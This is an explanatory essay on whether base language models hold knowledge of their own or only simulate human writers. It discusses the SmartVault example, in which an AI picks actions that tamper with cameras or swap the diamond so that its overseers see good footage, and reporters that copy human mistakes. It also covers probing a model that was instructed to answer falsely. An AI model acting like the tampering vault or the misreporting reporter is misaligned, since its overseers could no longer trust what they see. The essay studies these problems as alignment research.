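# Whether a Base Language Model Has Latent Knowledge or Only Simulates Human Writers

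## What a base model is, and what "latent knowledge" could mean

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, most of them written by people. Such models can answer exam questions, continue stories and imitate particular authors, and researchers disagree about how to interpret these abilities. Some think the network has learned only to simulate the people and processes that write text, so it has no knowledge of its own to uncover. Others reply that predicting text well requires a model of the world the text describes. Still others accept that a base model may have knowledge of its own, but doubt that anyone can distinguish it from the beliefs of the characters whose words the model predicts.

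The dispute arose over one model, DeepMind's Chinchilla. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) tested contrast-consistent search, a method of looking for knowledge inside a network without labelled examples. A commenter objected that a base model like Chinchilla has no hidden knowledge to find. Assessing this objection requires knowing what the training rewards and what "knowledge" would mean in a system trained this way.

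### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and charges a penalty called log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Over a text of $T$ tokens the average penalty is

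$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour.

Suppose the words "If you break a mirror, you get" occur many times in the training documents. In 70% of cases the next token is "seven", as in seven years of bad luck, and in 30% it is "broken", as in broken glass. A model that assigns these tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a log loss of −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 when "seven" follows and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 when "broken" follows, which averages to 0.61. No other assignment has a lower average. A model that gave 0.9 to "broken" and 0.1 to "seven" would average 1.64. A model therefore minimises log loss by matching how often people write each continuation, whether or not it is true. The best prediction also depends on context. The split would be different in a physics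 textbook, so a model that recognises the kind of document or author will have a lower loss.

Training begins with random parameters. Stochastic gradient descent then draws a small random batch of text, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. It repeats this many times. The procedure strengthens whatever internal computation lowers the loss, without anyone writing facts, grammar or characters into the network.

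Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained Chinchilla in this way, with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens of text and AdamW, a refinement of plain gradient descent. They had first trained more than 400 smaller models to learn how the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$, and they fitted the formula

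$$\hat{L}(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but the constant $E$ stays the same. It is the loss of an ideal predictor, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. It corresponds to the 0.61 in the mirror example, but for the whole collection. Under this formula, a model with unlimited size and data would learn the real distribution of the text, and its loss could fall no further. The formula does not specify what a network must contain to get close to $E$, and this is what the parties disagree about.

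### Base models and post-training

The Chinchilla model in that paper is a base model, meaning it was trained only on next-token prediction. To make an assistant, developers add a second stage, post-training, in which they train the network on example dialogues or use reinforcement learning to reward the answers they prefer. Post-training does not require human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues turned the base model of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 into a chat assistant without them. But post-training always adds an objective besides predicting documents, so a result from an assistant may not hold for its base model.

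A base model also has no default speaker. Given a question, it continues the document, and the continuation may be an answer, another question from the same quiz, or a forum user's complaint. Experimenters get answers by writing a document in which a good answer is likely to come next, for instance by placing several solved questions, called few-shot examples, before the one they care about.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, written because some people would answer them falsely. Lin and colleagues distinguish two causes of error. The first is a failure to learn, which better prediction should fix. For example, GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is actually 152,643. The second is that people write false things, and the model imitates them. GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop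 a heart attack, a claim that people do make in writing. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement with high likelihood under the training distribution, and they expected better predictors to produce more of them.

Their 2021 results fitted that expectation. The most truthful model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, while a human participant did so on 94%. In the GPT-Neo/J family, also base models, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

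A year later Chinchilla broke the pattern. Hoffmann and colleagues report that it scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA with no examples in the prompt, while Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size, had scored 29.5%. Chinchilla's score rose to 58.5% with five examples and 66.7% with ten. Its parameters were the same in all three tests, so the network could evidently produce many correct answers that it did not give without examples. Perhaps the examples made the next line more likely to be one a careful answerer would write. Perhaps they mostly showed what sort of answer scores well on the test. Lin and colleagues had designed TruthfulQA for use without examples and suspected that adding them would overstate a model's truthfulness. In a footnote they also conceded that the state of interpretability research would make it hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer that it might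 give under other prompts.

### The SmartVault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard account of hidden knowledge in a predictor. Its running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond, with an AI system operating the actuators. The system's core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

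Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but their footage looks perfect. The predictor forecasts that footage correctly, which it could hardly do unless its internal computation reflected the tampering. This is an example of latent knowledge, which is information that a network represents or uses but that need not appear in its output.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and at least two very different reporters would do well on those cases. A direct translator expresses the predictor's own representation of the situation in human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions,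 and gives that as the answer.

To make the difference precise, the report supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator sets the human's variable by searching the predictor's points for the diamond. The human simulator instead applies the human's own reasoning to the footage and the actions alone. The two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss wherever people judge correctly, but the human simulator has a lower loss when a person labeling the training data makes a mistake, because it copies the mistake.

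An appendix to the report gives a reason to doubt that training would favour the translator as the simpler of the two. It imagines people living inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. They see only total cell counts over large areas, and they think in terms of moving objects. A translator has to store the cell pattern behind each kind of object, and the memory this takes grows in proportion to the object's size. The rules by which the people expect objects to behave grow more slowly, so with large enough objects, a program that simulates the people may be simpler. ARC therefore described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

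Paul Christiano had drawn the contrast earlier in 2021, in a post titled *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Suppose a system buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement. If it follows what Christiano calls the intended policy, it mentions the expected merger when someone asks what is going on. A system following the instrumental policy answers well only because good answers lower the loss. It might do so by predicting what a human would say, for example, but its answers go wrong on questions that humans could not have answered themselves. Christiano worried that training could easily produce the instrumental policy, especially in a system whose main job already involves predicting what people will do or say.

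The SmartVault is no longer a good analogy here, because a language model's task requires little besides modeling humans. The vault's predictor trains on camera data, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and human opinion enters only later, when people label examples for the reporter. A base language model is trained to predict what people wrote, so it learns about the world through their writing. Christiano and colleagues discuss a predictor that already contains a good model of humans, which the reporter could reuse, but they set this case aside because a reporter might just as well model humans on its own. This case is the normal one for a base language model. The term "human simulator" also changes meaning. In the ARC report it means a faulty reporter attached to a predictor that has better information, whereas in the argument about Chinchilla it means the predictor itself. The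 question in that argument is whether a direct translator would have anything to translate.

The report doesn't formally define knowledge, but it gives informal criteria for clear cases. The question should be about something definite in the world, and the system should be able to predict how people talk about it. Some feature of the system's computation should correlate robustly with the fact, and that correlation should cause a lower loss. For a language model, meeting these criteria would require evidence that the network contains information about a fact, and further evidence that it uses that information to predict text.

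### Activations and probes

Most of the evidence of the first sort comes from probes. While a network processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 8,192 activations per token. A linear probe takes one such list, $h$, and computes $\sigma(w\cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs labelled true and false statements through the model, adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the output is near 1 for the true ones and near 0 for the false ones, and then tests the probe on new statements. Alain and Bengio named these classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They stressed that a probe leaves the network unchanged and measures only how well a linear boundary separates the classes at a given layer.

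A probe that succeeds on new statements shows that the activations carry information correlated with the labels. Belinkov writes in his review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that what else it shows "is less obvious". In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues still urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

A probe may track something other than truth. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested probes and prompting methods that use no labels for the task. On a set of political claims, most of these methods sorted the statements by political leaning rather than truth, even though the prompt clearly specified truth. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is a base model, judging by its name.

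A probe may also find real information that the model does not use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a post-trained model, when it was instructed to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, then again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. Only 11 to 14% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Deleting shared features reversed the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, while deleting features that only the probe ranked highly reversed it on 6%, and deleting random ones on 1%. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they ranked the features on half of the data and tested the deletions on the other half. Because these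 numbers come from a post-trained model instructed to deceive, they can't be assumed to hold for base models. For both kinds of model, though, researchers need to intervene on the network before claiming that it uses a feature.

A failed probe, like a successful one, is inconclusive. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) points out that when a linear probe finds nothing at one position, the information may still be elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

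Even a probe that passes all these checks still has the problem of the two reporters. Researchers train and test truth probes on statements that people already know to be true or false. For nearly all of these statements, "this is true" and "a well-informed writer would say this" have the same label.

### Five readings of "knowledge distinct from human simulation"

People disagree about base models partly because "latent knowledge" can mean any of five things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

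1. Facts about a described situation that no character in it believes. A story mentions a fire in the study where a family keeps a will. In the next chapter two heirs, who have heard nothing about the fire, go to fetch it. Neither of them thinks the will is gone and the narrator has not said so, but the likely continuation has them standing over ashes. A predictor that tracked only the heirs' beliefs would get this wrong. A defender of the simulator view can still accept the example, since the author of the story presumably knew about the will, and the model may be simulating the author.

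2. Facts about a writer that the writer did not state. Someone's use of articles and prepositions can betray a first language, and their vocabulary a profession. Both help to predict the next sentence. This is knowledge about the simulated person, and it need not come out in anything that person would say. Any good simulator of writers has to have it, so finding it in a base model does not count against the simulator view.

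3. Facts that no writer knew. Two medical papers might each report half of a connection that nobody has drawn, or a regularity might show up only across millions of documents that no one person could read. This reading is closest to the SmartVault, where the predictor has information that its human overseers lack. TruthfulQA cannot test it, because Lin and colleagues backed the reference answers to each question with an existing source.

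4. Facts about the model itself, such as whether it is able to answer a given question correctly. The people who wrote the training documents could not have described the abilities of a network that did not exist yet. Such self-knowledge is also different from the uncertainty in the model's output. The 0.7 and 0.3 of the mirror example measure how writers differ, and a model with complete information about mirrors would output the same two numbers.

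5. A store of beliefs that belongs to the model and not to any character. This would be a standing representation of how things are, which stays the same whoever is speaking and from which the model works out both what an informed speaker will say and where an ignorant one will go wrong. The difficulty lies in the word "belongs". A reference library that the network consulted for every character would stay the same too, and it might contain nothing but the consensus of the people who wrote the documents.

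ARC's informal criteria are weaker than the fifth reading. They require a feature that lowers the loss by tracking a fact, and a network could have such a feature for the burnt will, the writer's first language or the unnoticed medical connection without itself being a believer. Someone can therefore deny that a base model has beliefs and still expect a direct translator to find something worth reporting. Conversely, a model might have a stable store of beliefs but nothing worth reporting, because its investigators could have looked up every one of them.

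## The case that a base model only simulates people who write

In December 2023, a commenter objected to the Chinchilla experiments in an online discussion of the work by Farquhar and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues were already pessimistic about contrast-consistent search because they had concluded that it finds the most prominent feature of the activations, whether or not that feature has anything to do with knowledge. The commenter thought there was a more basic problem, which is that even a perfect method would find no knowledge in a base model that has none of its own.

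### The argument and its fallback

The comment took only a few sentences and left some steps unstated. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Gradient descent shapes a base model for a single task, which is to predict the next token of its training text.
2. That text comes from processes in which humans produce tokens.
3. The result of the training is a simulator of those processes and nothing more.
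4. A direct reporter needs knowledge that belongs to the model itself, and not to a process that the model simulates.
5. Therefore a base model has no secret latent knowledge to report, and a search of its activations will find only human simulators.

The commenter's conclusion covers only base models, since the commenter allowed that post-training might create latent knowledge by pushing a model towards one consistent kind of character. A member of the DeepMind team replied that they had picked Chinchilla for technical and organisational reasons, and that if they started again they would compare a base model with its fine-tuned counterpart. They had made only a quick check on an instruction-tuned model. The team member conceded that this was a significant limitation of the experiments, but said it did not change the conceptual points.

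The commenter used "human" very broadly, to include several authors, editors and reviewers working on one text, a Wikipedia community revising a page over years, and any fictional character as portrayed by a human author. The commenter also accepted that a model might recombine what it had learned and simulate entities that appear nowhere in the training data, with uncertain accuracy. This broad definition avoids easy counterexamples, such as an encyclopedia article that is better than any of its editors could have written alone, but it also covers much of the non-human world. For example, people build a weather station and put its log online, but the numbers come from a thermometer, so simulating that process well requires predicting the temperature.

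Another participant suggested that a base model would benefit from recognising when a character makes a false claim. The commenter asked what "false" meant here, arguing that training gives a network no access to objective facts, only to text and whatever approximately Bayesian reasoning it can do on that text. The network might therefore detect that a claim contradicts general human opinion, but the commenter did not see how it could detect that general opinion is itself mistaken.

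As a fallback, the commenter suggested that the closest thing to latent knowledge in a base model would be a Bayesian average of all human opinion on a question, before the network adjusts it for the biases of whoever is writing. For example, the average opinion might be that breaking a mirror has no effect on luck. If the document looks like a page of folklore, the network would then shift its prediction towards seven years of bad luck.

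"Averaging" opinions could mean counting them or weighing them as evidence. Suppose ten thousand web pages repeat the mirror superstition, most of them copied from one another. Counting gives the superstition ten thousand votes. A Bayesian reasoner instead asks how likely people would be to write these pages if the claim were false. Since people readily copy superstitions, the pages are very weak evidence. Weighing opinions this way can produce a conclusion that contradicts the majority, and might even contradict every individual writer. The commenter later moved toward this second meaning. After an exchange about children who look for cookies that someone has already eaten, the commenter withdrew the word "averaged" and conceded that a large model might discover things that no human had.

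The commenter also guessed that the pooled opinion would be about halfway through the layers, around layer 40 of 80 in Chinchilla, because the network would first work out the average and then apply the biases that suit the context. The comment offered no experiment, but the guess is testable. If it is right, a probe at that depth should give the same answer whoever is speaking, while probes nearer the output should give answers that vary with the speaker. An investigator could then read off the pooled opinion and separately study the circuitry that adjusts it to fit the speaker.

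If a base model pools writers' opinions, the conclusion that it only simulates people who write is much weaker than it sounds. The pooled opinion may differ from that of every writer or character, and the model's output may not state it. Where the pooled opinion is correct and helps prediction, it would meet ARC's informal criteria for knowledge.

### Simulators, characters and role play

The comment fits a picture of language models that became common among alignment researchers in 2022. In this picture, a base model relates to the text it generates as the laws of physics relate to the objects that obey them. The network supplies a rule for producing the next token from the text so far, and applying the rule repeatedly generates the text. The characters who appear in the text, called simulacra, may have goals and beliefs, but the rule has none. We attribute a failed exam to the student rather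 than to the laws of physics. Similarly, a wrong answer from a base model shows only what one simulacrum says under one prompt. On this view, the examples that raised Chinchilla's TruthfulQA score changed the character but not the rule.

The people who developed this picture did not draw the commenter's conclusion from it. They thought that GPT models store a vast amount of knowledge, and that no single prompt reliably brings out what a model "actually" knows. They also pointed out that many tokens do not depend on anyone's goals. To predict the year in a timestamp, for instance, a model has to get something right about the world, so training on such tokens improves its model of the world. But they denied that there is an agent behind the characters with aims or a point of view of its own.

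Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this view to dialogue agents that consist of a base model continuing a script. They argue that such an agent never settles on one character. If someone plays twenty questions with the agent and asks it to think of an object, it doesn't pick one and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up and regenerates the reply that reveals the object several times, the agent will sometimes name different objects, each consistent with the whole game. In their view, the model likewise keeps open a range of characters who could have produced the conversation so far, and this range narrows as the conversation continues.

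Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions", and that a dialogue agent is "role-play all the way down". One of their examples is an agent whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Asked for the current champions, it may answer France, the winners in 2018. They argue that the agent is playing a knowledgeable and honest person from 2018, who would believe this answer, and that the agent itself does not believe it.

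This sounds like the commenter's view, except that Shanahan and colleagues need a notion of information that the model has in order to distinguish kinds of falsehood. An agent that is making things up will give widely varying answers when someone regenerates the reply, while an agent that is playing an honest speaker but has incorrect information encoded in its weights will keep giving roughly the same wrong answer. An agent playing a deceiver may also be consistent within one conversation, but its deception should show when people with different knowledge ask it the same question. So on their account the weights contain information, correct or not, which a character may or may not express. They also take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its simulacra. They argue against attributing beliefs to a base model, but leave open what a probe would find.

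One of the inventors of contrast-consistent search had already reached a view close to the commenter's, but for a different reason. This researcher guessed in 2022 that the language models of the time might represent only features that correspond very roughly to what a human would say is true. A far more capable model might also represent what it takes to be true itself, even if its developers still trained it to predict text. Suppose a prompt contains a series of questions too hard for any human, each followed by its correct answer. The best prediction is that the next answer will also be correct, so it would help the model to represent which answer is correct.

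This researcher would attribute the absence of such a feature to the models' limited ability, whereas the commenter thinks it follows from the training objective and should hold at any scale. Experiments on Chinchilla cannot settle the disagreement, because both expect to find only human opinion there. Their predictions differ for a much stronger base model.

### How closely base models match human writers

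The simulator view has a mathematical form. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* describes a language model as a weighted mixture of text-producing processes, with weights that follow Bayes' rule as the context grows:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\sum_s P(s\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\;p_s(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

Here $s$ runs over the processes, $p_s$ is the prediction that would be right if process $s$ were producing the text, and $P(s\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$ is the probability that $s$ is producing it, given the text so far.

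Suppose only two kinds of people write about broken mirrors. Collectors of superstitions follow "you get" with "seven" 90% of the time, and physics teachers do so 10% of the time. If the collectors have a weight of 0.75, the probability of "seven" is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If physics teachers are nine times as likely as collectors to write the preceding paragraph, Bayes' rule changes the odds for a collector from 3 to 1 to 1 to 3, and the probability of "seven" drops to 0.3.

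Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use the same formula but replace the sum with an integral over an author's possible states (emotions, beliefs, goals and so on). If the formula describes base models well, they should imitate a population of human speakers better than post-trained models do, because post-training pushes a model towards a single voice. Kang and colleagues tested this on seven pairs of open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each pair made up of a base model and its post-trained version. The models had to write a human speaker's next turn in dialogues from five collections, including Reddit threads, people's chats with AI systems, and conversations about bookings and travel plans. The base models continued the dialogue, while the post-trained ones were told to simulate the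 user.

One of Kang and colleagues' measures, MAUVE, compares a set of generated texts with a set of human texts. A text-embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score reflects how much the two sets overlap in the resulting space. A score of 1 means that the sets are statistically indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and on two collections of human–AI chats, and the post-trained models scored substantially lower, by varying amounts. Kang and colleagues also compared the probability each model assigned to the human turns with the probability it assigned to its own. For base models the two were nearly equal, as they should be if both kinds of turn come from the same distribution. Post-trained models assigned far higher probability to their own turns.

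The difference is clear in the travel-planning dialogues. In one, the traveller had a private list of ten preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the travel assistant opened by asking how they were doing. The human participant said they were fine, and the base model replied similarly. The post-trained model said it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, post-trained models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 of their assigned preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

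The advantage varies by model. Kang and colleagues also labelled each turn in the booking dialogues by its function, such as requesting or informing, and measured how far the distribution of three-function sequences differed from the human one, where 0 means identical. The base version of Mistral-Small-24B scored 0.330 and the post-trained version 0.346. The gap was wider for Qwen3-14B, at 0.331 for the base version and 0.389 for the post-trained one. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B was slightly closer to people than the base version, at 0.321 against 0.325.

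These results are good evidence that a model trained on human text writes like a population of humans. But the commenter's opponents expect this too, because any network that predicts text nearly perfectly will match the distribution of human writing, whether or not it also has knowledge of its own.

### From the training target to the contents of the network

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from what training rewards to what the network contains. Two networks that give tokens the same probabilities have the same log loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. One network could keep a separate set of facts for every kind of writer, while another keeps a single set and records how each kind of writer departs from it. Both could imitate human dialogue equally well, and Shanahan and colleagues could describe both as role-playing, but only the second contains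 an account of the facts that doesn't depend on the speaker.

The commenter's guess about the layers describes a network with a single stock. The guess may be right, but it doesn't follow from the training objective, which the other design would satisfy just as well. Anyone who makes this guess has already accepted that what the network contains is an empirical question.

Describing the model as a mixture doesn't resolve this problem either, because many different mixtures give the same predictions. The 0.7 for "seven" could come from the collectors and the physics teachers, from one kind of writer who chooses "seven" 70% of the time, or from two kinds, one that always writes "seven" and one that always writes "broken", with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* points out that every language model has two trivial decompositions. One has a single component, the model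 itself, with a weight of 1. The other has a component for every possible text, which always prints that text. So merely saying that a base model is a mixture of text-producing processes doesn't rule anything out.

The claim has content only if there is some reason to decompose the model into simulated people rather than something else. One option is to choose whichever decomposition is most useful. If a model writes a conversation between Caesar and Cicero, and historians of the late Roman Republic are best at predicting what comes next, it makes sense to speak of a simulated Caesar and a simulated Cicero. On this interpretation, however, the simulator view is only advice about whom to consult, not a claim about the model's activations. *Remarks* rejects this interpretation as incomplete and predicts that some objective structure in trained models will determine the right decomposition,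 but does not specify that structure.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues more generally that people who dwell on next-token prediction are confusing an optimisation target with what the optimisation produces. Evolution optimised the human genome for survival and reproduction, but it could not put a person's native vocabulary or their mother's face into the genome, so what evolution selected for is a poor guide to what a particular person knows. The comparison supports the distinction between target and product. It is less useful for working out what the product contains, because people learn their mothers' faces by looking at them, and a base model has only text.

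The Bayesian part of the argument also assumes that stochastic gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning, which one contributor to the discussion *What is a good mathematical framing for 'personas'?* describes as strongly suspected but not yet proven. If the approximation is poor, a base model may contain neither accurate simulations of writers nor a sensibly weighted pool of their opinions. The same contributor notes that some parts of a model's picture of the world have nothing to do with human-like behaviour, and thinks "persona" is the wrong word for them.

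Despite these objections, a narrower version of the argument holds. Suppose every writer shares a false belief and no text contains evidence of the error. Representing the truth would not lower the model's loss on any text, so training would not favour it. The commenter's conclusion looks right for facts that leave no trace in the text. But this is because the evidence is missing, so a model trained in some other way on the same evidence would do no better.

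### What a direct translator could still report

The argument also depends on the two meanings of "human simulator". The DeepMind team had used the term in ARC's sense when they wrote that human simulators and direct reporters might satisfy a consistency check equally well. They added that such a reporter need not be limited to human-level performance, because it simulates what a person would expect to see, and a person can have expectations about superhuman machines. Even if a base model is a human simulator in the commenter's sense, as a predictor, the reporters attached to it need not all be human simulators in ARC's sense.

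Given an English essay by a native Russian speaker, a perfect simulator of writers would represent the writer's first language in order to predict their articles and prepositions. A direct translator would report what the network represents and answer "Russian". A reporter that simulated a typical reader might answer "English", because most readers would not notice the signs of Russian. The direct translator would be right, even though the network only simulates people. The argument therefore does not rule out latent knowledge of facts about the writer, or of the fire that no character in a story knows about.

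Whether the argument rules out a model discovering facts that no writer knew depends on which view its defender adopts. The original comment suggests the stricter view, that the network can contain only the opinions of simulated people, which would exclude a medical connection that nobody has drawn. The fallback suggests that the network can also pool those opinions by Bayesian reasoning, in which case it might find such a connection by combining two papers written by people who had not read each other's work.

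Knowledge that a base model has about itself would contradict the argument most clearly. If the model represents an estimate of whether it can answer a given chemistry question, and uses that estimate to predict text, then the network contains something besides a simulator of writers, and the third premise is false. Self-knowledge is therefore a better test of the argument than general knowledge, which an informed writer could always have supplied.

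That leaves a store of beliefs that belongs to the model, which the commenter denies a base model has. The fallback allows for a store of opinion that stays the same whoever is speaking, but attributes it to humanity. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whose opinions these are, which a probe cannot settle. It is easier to investigate whether base models have a common store at all. On that question, Kang and colleagues write that both base and post-trained models struggle to "unknow" things when they play someone with little education. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually make them less often than people do.

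If a network consisted of separate simulated people, a simulated schoolchild should know only what a schoolchild knows. The extra knowledge that simulated schoolchildren show looks more like a common store that the network restricts imperfectly to suit the speaker. It could also have a more mundane cause, since people rarely write at length about subjects they don't understand, and a few lines of dialogue may not show how little a speaker knows.

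## The case that predicting text requires a model of the world behind it

Another participant in the 2023 discussion of the Chinchilla experiments argued that a base model should learn a concept of truth or reality separate from what any speaker believes. People write about events as well as beliefs, and events often surprise everyone involved. A concept of reality would therefore help a network predict text, even if it learned that concept entirely from human writing.

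### The empty kitchen

The participant's example was a short story. A mother bakes cookies, and her children all say they want to eat the cookies in the kitchen. They don't know that their father has already eaten every one. The children go into the kitchen, and the model has to continue the story. The average opinion of the children is that there are cookies in the kitchen, but a good predictor has to continue with no cookies there. GPT-4, a post-trained model, wrote that the children would find no cookies and might then wonder where they went or try to make more.

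The children's beliefs still matter for other parts of the text, such as anything one of them says in the hallway before the door opens. The table gives invented probabilities for four versions of the story.

| What happened | Child asks for a cookie in the hallway | Plate turns out to be empty |
|---|---|---|
| Father ate the cookies and the children don't know | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Father ate the cookies in front of the children | 0.1 | 0.95 |
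| Nobody ate the cookies and the children expect them | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Nobody ate the cookies, but the father told the children he had | 0.1 | 0.05 |

What the child says depends only on what the children believe, while the state of the plate depends only on what happened. If all four versions are equally common, a model that tracks only beliefs can do no better than assign an empty plate a probability of 0.5, which gives an average log loss of 0.69 at that point. A model that also tracks the cookies averages 0.20. Tracking only the cookies raises the loss in the hallway from 0.33 to 0.69.

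The facts also affect what people say later. Once the children have seen the plate, they change their minds and start asking who ate the cookies. So even a transcript of only their conversation would be hard to predict without keeping track of the plate. The participant borrowed the novelist Philip K. Dick's definition of reality as what doesn't go away.

One correct continuation is weak evidence that a model does any of this. The word "unbeknownst" suggests that someone is about to be disappointed, and a network could learn that pattern without representing a kitchen. A better test would keep the word and change the outcome, such as by having a grandmother secretly refill the plate. Tests like this have given mixed results. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how well language models reason about beliefs, and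 that some studies have tested them with changes people would probably ignore, such as what an object in the story is made of. The cookie example shows what a good predictor would have to get right, and probes on similar stories can show whether a network represents the facts and the beliefs separately.

### One reality with small deviations

As with the burnt will, a defender of the simulator view can say that the model is simulating a storyteller who knew the facts. The participant anticipated this objection. A network could learn what the average teller of such stories takes to be true within the story, and learn something similar for every other kind of document and every story within a story. But this would be complicated and hard to learn, and the participant expected such a network to predict badly. It is simpler to keep one model of reality and encode everything else as small deviations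 from it.

Fiction illustrates this. A fantasy novel breaks only a few of the real world's rules, so water is still wet and fire usually burns. If fantasy worlds differed from ours in most respects, readers would need long training for each one. The participant thought this holds even for extreme cases like Greg Egan's novels, where a small change to the equations of physics produces a new universe, because readers still have to start from the ordinary one.

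Suppose there are a million facts and a thousand kinds of writer, each of which departs from the facts on a thousand points. A network that stored a complete picture of the world for each kind of writer would need a billion entries. One that stored the facts once, plus a list of exceptions for each kind of writer, would need two million. It would also learn faster, because it could use a fact learned from a cookery book to predict a novel, instead of having to learn that fact again from each kind of text.

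The RLHF Book, a course on post-training, summarises a related debate from March 2023 over whether a language model has any identity beneath its characters. One side thought the model could be nothing but masks. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. This is a good reason to expect the characters to share machinery, but that machinery might consist of grammar and general habits of inference, with few facts. The economy argument goes further because it concerns the facts themselves.

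However, the most compact shared picture is not always the true one. Suppose 900 of the thousand kinds of writer believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice. A network that stores this belief as its default needs 100 exceptions, while one that stores the truth needs 900. But the truth also helps predict other text, such as repair records for tall towers, insurance claims and weather data. A network with the wrong default would need exceptions for all of these, which can make the truth the more compact choice. So the economy argument gives a reason to expect truth over consensus only where the truth helps predict enough text besides people's statements of opinion. Researchers can vary this balance directly in small models trained on artificial text.

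### A model with no oracle of facts

The commenter who started the dispute objected that a network has only its training text and no separate source of objective facts, and asked how it could find out that general opinion is wrong.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token prediction to predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. Someone facing a tiger predicts best by knowing that tigers pounce, so the brain ends up with a model of tigers even though it only ever receives sense data. The comparison shows that a learner can model things it never has direct access to, but not that text is as informative as the senses. A person can also walk around an object to check a guess about it, while a base model in training has no influence over which document comes next.

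Text can contain evidence of facts that its writers missed. Suppose the lead pipes in a town are making people ill, and nobody there suspects it. Twenty letters mention stomach pains, unusual tiredness or a neighbour who recovered after moving away, and each letter is 1.5 times as likely to exist if the water is harmful as if it is safe. One such letter is very weak evidence, but if all twenty are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the water is harmful by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, so odds of 1 to 100 become about 33 to 1. If all twenty letters repeat one person's complaint, the odds change only by a factor of 1.5. To infer such a fact, a predictor needs traces of it that reached the text by different routes.

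The commenter conceded that a large model might discover things no human had, provided that the training text contains enough evidence and the discovery helps predict tokens. The commenter also thought such a discovery would be easier if people had already written about the subject. In the commenter's revised view, a base model has a toolkit of world-model elements and can work out when each one applies. The commenter agreed that a method for eliciting latent knowledge could try to locate these elements, and so gave up the original claim that a base model has nothing for such a method to find.

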